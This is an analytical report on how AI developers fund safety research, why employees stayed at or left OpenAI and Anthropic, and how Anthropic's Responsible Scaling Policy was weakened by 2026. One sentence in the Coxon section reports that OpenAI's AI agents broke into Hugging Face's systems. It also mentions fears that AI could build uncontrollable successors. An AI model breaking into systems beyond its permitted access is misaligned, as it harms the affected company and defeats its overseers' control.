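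In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. Anthropic would have to raise its 6% more than fivefold to match that. But a budget also pays for salaries, and safety may take up a larger share of Anthropic's researchers than of its chips. Ethical use could also include much work unrelated to catastrophes.

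OpenAI's 20% was a share of a different total, the company's whole computing supply rather than only what it used for research. Gan cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that all research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's computing costs in 2024 and about half in 2025. These estimates include some safety work but do not list it separately, so they cannot be used to compare OpenAI with Anthropic's 6%.

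### Taking chips from customers or from research

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a regulator should take extra chips for safety research from customers or from capability research. Gan's model follows one developer through a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the best human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, and the developer uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Safety therefore gets about 9% of the computing power used for research, somewhat more than Anthropic's 6%.

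In the model, the speed of capability research grows with the square root of the computing power it uses. Halving its share of computing power cuts its speed to about 71% of the previous level and delays the end of the period by 4.1 months. The delay would be 7.5 months if the developer's stock of chips were not doubling every six months. Safety research also has diminishing returns, and half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated chips because a developer also learns by studying the models it has already released. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% increases learning by only about a fifth.

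The danger in any month is:

hazard = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

Here h is the risk of spending a month at a given level of capability, for example because people have more opportunities to misuse the model. The risk of each step up in capability is k (unrelated to the k in the acceptance condition), and pace is how fast capability rises. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of risk. Slowing capability research adds risk by increasing the months spent at each level, but it also lets safety knowledge build up before more dangerous models arrive. With Gan's numbers the second effect is larger, so a unit of safety compute reduces the danger by 25% more if it is taken from capability research than if it is taken from customers.

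Gan compares the two options by how much service customers lose. Taking chips from customers reduces their service during the dangerous period, but every new model arrives on time. Taking chips from capability research preserves current service but makes customers wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for more computing power, because the developer needs half of its chips for capability research until the period ends. Customers lose much more from the delay if they could use all those chips immediately than if they could not.

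At the funding threshold, customers lose the same amount for a given reduction in risk whether the chips come from them or from capability research. In the baseline, the threshold is where customers use 63.5% of the chips after the dangerous period. If they would use more than that, they lose so much from delay that they should give up the chips now. If they would use less, some chips should come from capability research too. The table shows the two cases Gan compares, starting from a policy that has already raised safety's share to about 15% by taking chips from customers. Both scales are specific to the model, so only the ratios matter.

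| Source of one more unit of safety compute | Reduction in danger | Services lost | Reduction per unit of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3.29 | 39.3 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers later use 95% of chips | 4.10 | 66.1 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers later use 45% of chips | 4.10 | 37.1 | 0.111 |

Gan then lets the regulator take 11.5% of the services that customers would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If safety research gets a constant share of computing power, that share can rise from 5% to 14.8%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Giving safety research a larger share early and a smaller one later lowers the probability to 51%. Under this policy, safety research starts with more than a third of all computing power and returns to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Safety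 knowledge gained early protects against all the later danger, and customers lose less because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models then. Letting the regulator slow capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one more percentage point.

If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the front-loaded policy reduces it to 14%. These figures follow from assumed risks and are not estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and used 25% as a lower case. Gan also assumed that safety research is quite effective, setting its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. If the research is only a quarter as productive, the probability at full speed is 97.9%, and raising safety's share to 14.5% reduces it only to 96.8%. The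 baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the 18-month period.

Whether customers or capability research should give up chips for safety research also depends on the assumptions. If capability research uses more than 64% of the chips, it should give some up no matter how many chips customers could use later, because losing a percentage point at that level slows it very little. At least 62% of Anthropic's spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers in 2025, and at least 73% did in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes from the later figure that extra computing power for safety should now come from capability research. The conclusion is tentative, because free users and internal use could account for enough of the 73% to put capability research below 64%.

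Anthropic would probably find those chips the hardest to give up. Gan infers that the company already sells less computing power than customers would buy in order to keep more for research, which would mean it values research chips above the revenue they could earn, partly because they help it stay ahead of competitors. In the model, the developer has no aims of its own and obeys the regulator, and rivals appear only as a 12-month limit on any delay. The model can show which sacrifice is smaller for society, but not whether a company would make it voluntarily.

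A company that believed Gan's numbers would have a selfish reason to adopt the front-loaded policy. In the lower-risk case, the policy reduces the chance of catastrophe by 11 percentage points. If a catastrophe would destroy a firm worth $1.5 trillion, that reduction saves the firm about $165 billion on average. Two months of Anthropic's revenue in the spring of 2026 came to roughly $8 billion. Gan measures lost services with an index that does not translate directly into revenue, but on this rough comparison the firm should adopt the policy unless rivals undid about 95% of the reduction. A developer that spends much less on safety may therefore expect the research to achieve far less than Gan assumes, or its rivals to cancel most of the benefit.

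Other proposals would take chips from capability research only when AI becomes dangerous enough. IFP, an American think tank, suggests setting risk thresholds for research that AI systems carry out themselves. If a company crossed one, policymakers would encourage it to move resources, including computing power, from that research to serving customers or to safety work.

Any such rule must distinguish safety research from capability research. Cloud providers can see whether chips are training a model or answering requests, but the purpose of an experiment is harder to establish, and a company could meet a target by relabelling work it already does. Some safety research also makes models more capable. The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 avoids the problem because, as Gan points out, it sets no amount of computing power for safety.

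### Safety work that customers pay for

Companies don't need a promise or a regulator to make them do safety work that earns money. Tsoy, whose model includes the fees clients pay for safer AI, gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbot may offer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies have a reason to pay for fewer mistakes even if the chatbot's developer isn't liable for them and the developer's reputation doesn't suffer.

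In Tsoy's model, a client's cost for each unit it produces is a + b/n^β. The amount of safety training data is n, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of errors when there is little data. β determines how quickly those errors become rarer as the data grows. Suppose errors cost all clients together $100 million a year and β is 0.5. Four times as much data halves the errors and saves the clients $50 million. If the developer gets half of this through higher fees, it earns $25 million, so the extra training pays for itself at any cost below that. At a cost of $40 million the developer refuses, although it and its clients would together be $10 million better off. (These figures are invented and ignore changes in the clients' sales.)

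Client agencies can also train the model further on their own data. Competition generally pushes them to spend more on this than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take business from the others. The developer lacks this incentive because its safety training benefits all the agencies at once. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety would increase investment, but a very strict one could reduce profits enough to slow AI adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

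This reasoning works for errors that happen often. An agency can count its complaints, estimate what they cost and notice when a new model reduces them. But no client can observe that a catastrophe ten years away has become 0.1 percentage points less likely. Developers also cannot collect many examples of such a catastrophe to train on, so there is no reason to expect its probability to fall along the same smooth curve. Even a client that believed the danger had fallen would have little reason to pay extra, because it would be just as protected if somebody else paid.

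OpenAI's change of approach in May 2024 moved its safety work closer to the kind that customers pay for. Testing a model before release can uncover faults that would annoy customers, whereas the Superalignment team's research on superintelligence had no customers yet. Altman and Brockman gave a scientific reason for the change, writing that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward". Many safety researchers would agree, so the commercial advantage does not prove that the reason was a pretext. Anthropic counts work that serves safety and capability equally as capability research, which keeps some profitable work out of its 6%. But the 6% can still include projects that mainly serve safety and also make Claude easier to sell.

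## Employees who stayed, threatened to leave or resigned

Researchers have no vote on how a company allocates its chips, but they can leave, and a frontier developer that lost most of them could not train its next model. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, nearly all of the company's employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The board's job included putting safety before profit, so some observers concluded that the staff had put profit first.

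### The revolt at OpenAI

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company, and its directors had to serve the nonprofit's mission of making AI benefit humanity. When they dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November, they announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Brockman lost his position as chairman and resigned the same day.

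By Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered the two men a new research unit, and OpenAI's employees were signing a letter to the board. They wrote that they might resign and join the unit, where Microsoft had assured them of jobs, unless the directors reinstated both men and then stepped down. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed (738, in one widely reported count). Altman was back within a week and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, so the staff did not have to carry out their threat.

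The signatories had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and his return allowed it to go ahead. A mass move to Microsoft might have made the shares worthless, but Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised to match OpenAI's pay. Money was probably a stronger motive for long-serving staff than for recent recruits, who made up about half of the signatories because OpenAI had roughly doubled its workforce during 2023. The recruits must have had few shares ready to sell, though they too had future equity to protect.

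The staff could have chosen money over safety only if they knew what safety benefit they were turning down, and the board did not describe one. Emmett Shear, whom the directors hired as interim chief executive that weekend, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI came to a similar conclusion and attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust.

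Helen Toner, one of the directors, did bring up safety on a podcast in May 2024, when she said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever testified in a lawsuit in 2025 that he had also written a 52-page memo for other directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. The staff had seen none of this when they signed. In the acceptance condition, they could see C clearly, but the board had given them no reason to think d was above zero.

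Even an employee who suspected a hidden safety reason for the dismissal could have signed the letter in good conscience. If everyone had left, the same people would have continued the same research at Microsoft without a nonprofit board above them, so k would have been close to zero or even negative. Sutskever signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Leike publicly called on the board to resign in November. Six months later he resigned in protest over safety, so greed is a poor explanation for that call.

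Loyalty and peer pressure also influenced employees. Many owed their jobs to Altman and admired him, and they had watched the board remove him without warning. As more people signed, signing came to carry almost no risk, while anyone who refused risked having to explain why to managers who would soon be back in charge. Business Insider reported the following month that some employees had felt pressure to sign and that few wanted to work for Microsoft. The last few hundred signatures are therefore weaker evidence of what employees wanted than the first few hundred.

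All these motives gave employees a reason to sign, so nobody can tell from the signatures how much money they would have given up for safety. The episode is better evidence about the limits of a board's power. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to impose a large loss on the company, but they could not use it when employees could leave together and had heard no good reason to accept the loss.

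### Kokotajlo's equity and OpenAI's exit terms

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly once it got close to human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose vested equity, which they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from its share sales, which were the only practical way to turn equity into money because the company was not listed on a stock market.

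Kokotajlo refused to sign. He valued his vested equity at about $1.7 million, which he said was around 85% of his family's net worth. This sum is close to the $2 million in the invented example of a researcher who resigns in protest, for whom a slightly better chance of survival was worth about $19. Self-interest therefore cannot explain the refusal. Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI, and he expected that giving up the equity would leave him free to criticise the company.

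He kept the equity in the end. After the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox in May 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained similar powers. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from their promise not to criticise it. It later gave former employees the same access to share sales as current staff.

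Kokotajlo permanently lost only his salary and unvested equity, as anyone who resigns does. His refusal is still strong evidence that he was willing to give up money, because when he refused, he expected to lose most of what his family owned. Its effect is also easy to identify, since hundreds of other people became free to speak without losing money.

Leike left in May 2024. His complaint about computing power was part of a wider disagreement with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, which he wrote had gone on for quite some time. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and he wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models. Less than two weeks later, he joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research.

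Leike presumably lost unvested equity at OpenAI, but he did not damage his career. If Anthropic paid him partly in shares, as is usual in the industry, the move may even have made him richer, because Anthropic's value has since grown much faster than OpenAI's. He could not have known in 2024 that this would happen. But a researcher who resigns with a good offer from a competitor loses far less than one who leaves the industry, so the resignation is weaker evidence of how much Leike was willing to give up.

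In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI or still did. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many dangers from AI involve nothing illegal. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish staff who made risk-related information public after such channels had failed.

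All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, apparently because they thought giving their names would harm them. The demands would mainly have made it less risky for employees to object. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down or give up revenue.

### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, went much further in September 2026 and publicly accused two companies of endangering everyone. He had worked on pretraining at OpenAI for almost three years before moving to Anthropic in May, reportedly because he thought it was more transparent about safety, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September and said he was leaving the industry.

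Anthropic employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon left after four, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He has not said how much the shares were worth. They would have started to vest in November, the month of Anthropic's stock market listing. By then most of his former colleagues had become multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026).

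Coxon also kept his OpenAI shares, which could be worth a lot of money if the company lists in 2027. In November he called them "blood money" but said he liked money, and after people mocked him for it he promised to give away the shares' value, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Owning these shares made it easier for him to forfeit his Anthropic shares. Until he made this promise, he also stood to lose money if his warnings damaged OpenAI.

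He criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Anthropic's staff, he said, understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe that no rival would be as careful. He most feared that AI systems would soon develop their own successors, which people might be unable to control.

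Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, although he thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. He also told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. In television interviews he said that current models posed no significant risk but that models might become very dangerous in about a year, or in two or three. He had no doubt that Amodei was sincere. But he argued that a company will cut corners if it takes ten years to build the technology safely and competition allows only two, as Infobae reported in *Podría pasar el año que viene* (2026).

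Colleagues did not think of Coxon as an activist. A friend once tried to persuade him to give up pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, but he carried on, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. At the time, he assumed governments would slow development if necessary. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, which made him much more worried. He raised his concerns with his managers at Anthropic and considered moving to a safety role there, but said even this "felt like being complicit in the race". Before leaving, he met Kokotajlo, who told him resigning was right.

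Many of Coxon's colleagues agreed with his warning. One Anthropic employee wrote in a private chat that "Jacob took the group chat public", according to The Irish Times. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Samuel Marks, who also leads a research team there, wrote in a personal capacity that the company's more senior employees were more worried than its junior ones, but neither he nor Hubinger resigned.

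### Doubts about Coxon's motives

Elon Musk, who owns both X and the rival developer xAI, wrote that the resignation looked like a setup. He found it suspicious that a new account with almost no earlier posts had received 120 million views, and called the affair a psychological operation. Tim Sweeney, chief executive of the games company Epic, thought the posts and reactions looked choreographed. Neither man offered evidence, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk cuestiona al investigador que renunció a Anthropic* (2026). Less than a week later, Musk said on a podcast that when many people from Anthropic and OpenAI call their models very dangerous, "we should believe them", as quoted in Legum's *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (2026).

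David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI until March 2026, made a more detailed case. According to *Follow the Power*, an article in the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, which takes his side, Sacks argued that somebody must have briefed the Wall Street Journal in advance, because it published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon's own announcement. Staff of advocacy groups shared the announcement within minutes. Some of these groups receive money from a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone. Sacks also objected that Coxon had produced no hidden memo or incident, only a forecast of what competition might make companies do.

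Coxon seems to have planned the publicity. He told CNN that he had drafted the announcement with a friend and asked other people to share it. The news site Pirate Wires later reported that a communications firm linked to well-known AI safety advocates had tried to book an interview for him on 9 September. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, when a Fox News presenter asked Coxon whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, he replied "Not at all". If the Pirate Wires report is accurate, that answer was at best misleading, which is a reason to be cautious about other claims that only Coxon can confirm.

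The publicity does not change what he gave up, and someone who sincerely fears a catastrophe has good reason to seek a large audience. He had forfeited the shares through which he would have profited if, as some critics suspected, Anthropic was using him to obtain regulation that would hurt smaller competitors. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and an employee's accusation that it was gambling with lives was unlikely to attract buyers. Sacks himself demanded a halt to the listing until the claims had been investigated, according to Ámbito's *Elon Musk criticó las declaraciones del exinvestigador de Anthropic*.

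His objection that Coxon brought no new evidence is stronger. Coxon partly agrees, since he rejects the label of whistleblower and says he only repeated in public what researchers discuss in private. His resignation is good evidence that he believed the danger was serious, but much weaker evidence that he was right. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, similarly admired Coxon's courage but questioned his predictions.

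### The case for leaving

A resignation can persuade people who would ignore an essay, because few employees would give up shares over a danger they did not believe in. Coxon's announcement reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). The same week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Amodei published his essay on pacing that Saturday and said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

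It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had already signed a letter in July calling for ways to slow down automated AI development. OpenAI had paused some of its training before Coxon resigned. Two days before his announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a post supporting voluntary slowdowns. Coxon's warning probably made it easier for executives to say publicly what several of them already thought.

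An employee considering resignation also cannot count on that kind of attention. Nolan notes that dramatic resignations are not uncommon in the industry, and most have had far less effect. The size of the reaction surprised Coxon himself. The acceptance condition uses the d that an employee can expect beforehand, which is much smaller than the effect of the industry's most famous resignation.

Conscience is a reason to leave that does not depend on d. Someone who thinks it wrong to help build a technology that may kill people can refuse even if the work will continue at the same speed without them. Drake Thomas, who stayed at Anthropic, said he respected Coxon's decision not to build models that could pose planetary-scale risks, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk califica las advertencias sobre la IA como “operación psicológica”* (2026).

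One objection is that a clear conscience does not make anyone else safer. An employee who could reduce the danger by staying may have a duty to do so, however uncomfortable it feels. It is also hard to decide where complicity ends. Coxon considers safety research at Anthropic part of the race, yet he advises ordinary people to keep using chatbots, whose revenue helps pay for the race.

Leaving also deprives the company of labour. Suppose a developer has 1,000 equally productive researchers, and one who would have stayed for another two years resigns. The replacement starts after six months and is 90% as productive. The company loses half a year of work while the post is empty and another 0.15 years afterwards. That is 0.65 years out of the 2,000 that its researchers would have worked in the period, enough to delay it by about six hours. If 100 researchers left, the delay would be about 24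 days. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that progress is proportional to labour.)

The true figure could be higher for a rare specialist, or for a large group that the company could not replace within six months. It could be zero for the industry as a whole if those who resign join a competitor. Leike moved to another frontier developer, while Coxon stopped working on frontier development completely.

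The effect of a resignation also depends on the job. Capability research slows a little when a pretraining researcher like Coxon leaves, whereas losing a safety researcher reduces the company's ability to make its models safe. Joe Benton, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, left shortly before Coxon for METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause harm. He did not leave in protest, and wrote that Anthropic had been great to him. He still works on safety, so the field lost less than Anthropic did.

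### The case for staying

The usual argument for staying is that someone else would do the work if the employee left. But this also makes staying look less valuable, because if a replacement would do nearly the same work, the employee contributes very little by staying. Staying makes a real difference only if the employee would do something a replacement wouldn't, such as object to a release, rather than just worry more about safety.

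Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon's resignation. Its organisers want to create stronger safeguards and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin wrote that people at AI companies might be wondering whether to leave too, and encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

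Acting as a group solves part of the individual employee's problem. One researcher's departure delays the company by a few hours, but it could not ignore a few hundred people who might leave together, as OpenAI's board discovered in 2023. Employees who are unwilling to act alone could also promise to act if enough others did. However, such a threat would be harder to organise over safety than over Altman's dismissal. In 2023, the staff wanted their old chief executive back, another employer was ready to hire them, and getting their way protected the value of their shares. A strike for slower development would threaten that value, and the strikers would have to agree on what the company must do before they went back to work. The Coalition has not yet shown that its members would accept a fall in the value of their shares.

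Other employees used their influence by speaking publicly. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to "slow down". Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Anna Wang, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that many of her colleagues wanted slower development so that they could work out a plan for reducing the risks. The OpenAI employees who signed "Right to Warn" in 2024 had concealed their names, so Steele's openness suggests that speaking had become less risky. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for regulation, called the change "a bit of a dam break" and said people had long kept quiet because they feared seeming too alarmist.

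Nobody has reported that Hubinger or Steele suffered for what they said. Hubinger's statement was probably less risky than it sounds, because it was a stronger version of Anthropic's position and didn't contradict it. Amodei himself gives high estimates of catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has long presented itself as the careful company. Better evidence of employees' influence would be a case where they made their company do something expensive that its executives had opposed, but the public record since 2023 contains few clear examples.

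Staff at several companies urged their executives to pause development after Coxon resigned. The executives were also under pressure to continue, because Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list their shares and Chinese developers had produced competitive models. They also feared that an agreement between rivals to slow down could break antitrust law, and OpenAI asked members of Congress for guidance on this, according to The Free Press Journal. Altman offered to slow down only if other companies did too, and the employees' pressure does not seem to have persuaded him to drop that condition.

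Coxon rejected the argument for staying to influence a company, saying that people who try to change one from inside end up perpetuating the race. Benton similarly thinks the industry's incentives make it extremely difficult even for people who care about the risks to put safety first. Employees may also deceive themselves, because those with valuable unvested shares have a financial reason to believe that staying is the responsible choice. That belief may still be true, but people in this position should be suspicious of an argument for doing what already pays them best.

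Employees who stay can see how new models behave months before the public does. They may notice a dangerous result that their managers have overlooked, or correct an executive who misunderstands one. Outsiders depend on what companies publish, and Benton pointed out that all the transparency about these risks is voluntary. Someone who leaves can describe the company as it was, but the field moves so fast that the description may be out of date within a year. But insiders usually have to keep what they learn secret, so if their managers ignore them, they may be unable to act on it.

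### How equity, contracts and the law affect who remains

Vesting encourages people to delay their objections. Shares usually vest in instalments, so employees often have another one to wait for, and when a company's value is rising quickly, the next may be worth more than years of salary. Mills writes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably received their shares. Coxon was unusual because he left before the first instalment. In December 2025, OpenAI reportedly dropped its own six-month waiting period for new recruits. Such a change means that employees who resign early forfeit less equity, though companies tend to make it to attract staff.

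By contrast, a researcher who can sell $5 million of vested shares no longer needs the salary and is freer to leave or to anger a manager. But if most of the money is still in company shares, the researcher loses money by saying anything that lowers their price. OpenAI's old exit terms made this conflict much worse by putting even vested equity at risk. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 and said that former employees who had signed them were free to criticise the company.

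Confidentiality agreements remain normal and have legitimate uses, since an employee who published details of a model's design could help competitors or criminals. But the same agreement may cover safety test results that the public would want to know, and a worried employee needs a lawyer to find out which disclosures the law protects. The law is clearer about reports to securities regulators. American rules forbid companies to stop employees from reporting possible violations of securities law to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and in 2024 whistleblowers complained to the commission that OpenAI's agreements had violated this rule.

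California adopted a law in 2025 that protects some employees of large frontier developers who warn of a catastrophic danger. It covers people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, provided they report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It probably wouldn't protect a pretraining researcher who posts his fears on social media, as Coxon did. The law also cannot restore equity that an employee gives up by resigning voluntarily.

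New York City's council has considered a proposal to give whistleblowers part of any fine that an AI company pays after they report a violation, according to Cattan and Nahmias (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to testify at NYC hearing on AI*. This could make up for some lost equity, but only if the company had broken a rule. Coxon, who testified before the council in October, had warned about what companies may do in future, for which there is no fine.

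Departures also change the balance of opinion among those who remain. If 20% of a company's researchers are seriously worried and half of these leave, the worried share falls to 11%. The worried researchers who stay have fewer allies in meetings, which gives them another reason to leave. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people there who worked on the long-term safety of very powerful AI had left. The company can hire new safety researchers, but they need time to gain the trust and seniority their predecessors had, and they still have most of their equity to earn.

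## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal

Employees who doubt that their managers will accept a costly delay have reason to want clear rules for delays set in advance. Anthropic published such rules in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It withdrew most of this promise in February 2026 and had never announced a pause under it.

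### The 2023 promise

The idea came from the testing nonprofit METR and Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that each developer state which capabilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. METR thought good policies of this kind would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough.

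Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered harmless systems such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which might give some instructions for building a weapon but nothing more useful than a search engine could provide. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed some ability to act on its own. Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophe as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It put off defining ASL-4 and above, but promised to write the ASL-4 safeguards before any of its models reached ASL-3.

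Each level had its own safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever it could build a stronger model but could not yet meet the safeguards that model required. At ASL-3, for instance, its security had to make it unlikely that criminals and other attackers without state backing would steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic also promised not to release an ASL-3 model if expert testers found a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse.

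Anthropic decided for itself which level a model had reached, so no outsider could trigger a pause. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees could not veto the change. Anthropic also assured customers that the policy would not affect current uses of Claude. In 2023 it therefore had to pay for tests and better security, but it did not have to pause.

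The promise had an exception from the start. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent.

### Small revisions before the large one

Anthropic widened this exception in October 2024, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also have to urge the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out that this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. But the exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was binding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024)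 opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated the phrase.

Anthropic also eased other requirements around the time it had to meet them. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, because it had found that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in distinct levels. On 14 May 2025, the same month it first applied the ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

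Anthropic gave a plausible technical reason for each of the three changes, but all three made the policy easier to comply with. For example, it argued that the main danger at ASL-3 came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a theft by one of a few capable employees would hardly affect that danger.

The policy also made Anthropic spend money it might otherwise have saved. Anthropic developed its classifiers against biological weapons to meet ASL-3, and they still lose the company business among biologists. It applied them before it was certain that any model required them, although it could have followed the letter of the policy and waited for proof.

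### What changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares its main clauses with those of 2023.

| Clause | 2023 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must pause or delay | Its models outgrow the safeguards for their level | It has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or all its close competitors are demonstrably safe and it is less so |
| When the delay can end | Anthropic has the safeguards | Anthropic can make a strong case for safety, has matched its competitors, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
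| If a careless rival is close | Anthropic must still pause, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic has no duty to delay |
| Who judges the risk | Anthropic, using its own tests | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the Trust if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks from rivals |
| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | The board, after consulting the Trust |
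| Safeguards for much stronger models | Binding, but mostly unwritten | Recommendations for the whole industry, with public goals for Anthropic |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay for as long as it keeps a significant lead. A delay costs Anthropic least in that situation, because customers cannot find an equally good model elsewhere. It also protects people most, because k, the share of the benefit that remains after rivals act, is close to one.

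Anthropic's promise to match its competitors is an example of conditional willingness, because it applies only if all of them can already make a strong case that their models are safe. If even one cannot, the promise does not bind Anthropic. That is probably the most common situation, since Amodei has said that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists its safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic used to require that more capable models be protected against theft by most governments' hackers, but now makes this a recommendation for the industry. The Trust gained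 some power, because Anthropic now needs its approval for any risky step it justifies mainly by pointing to its rivals.

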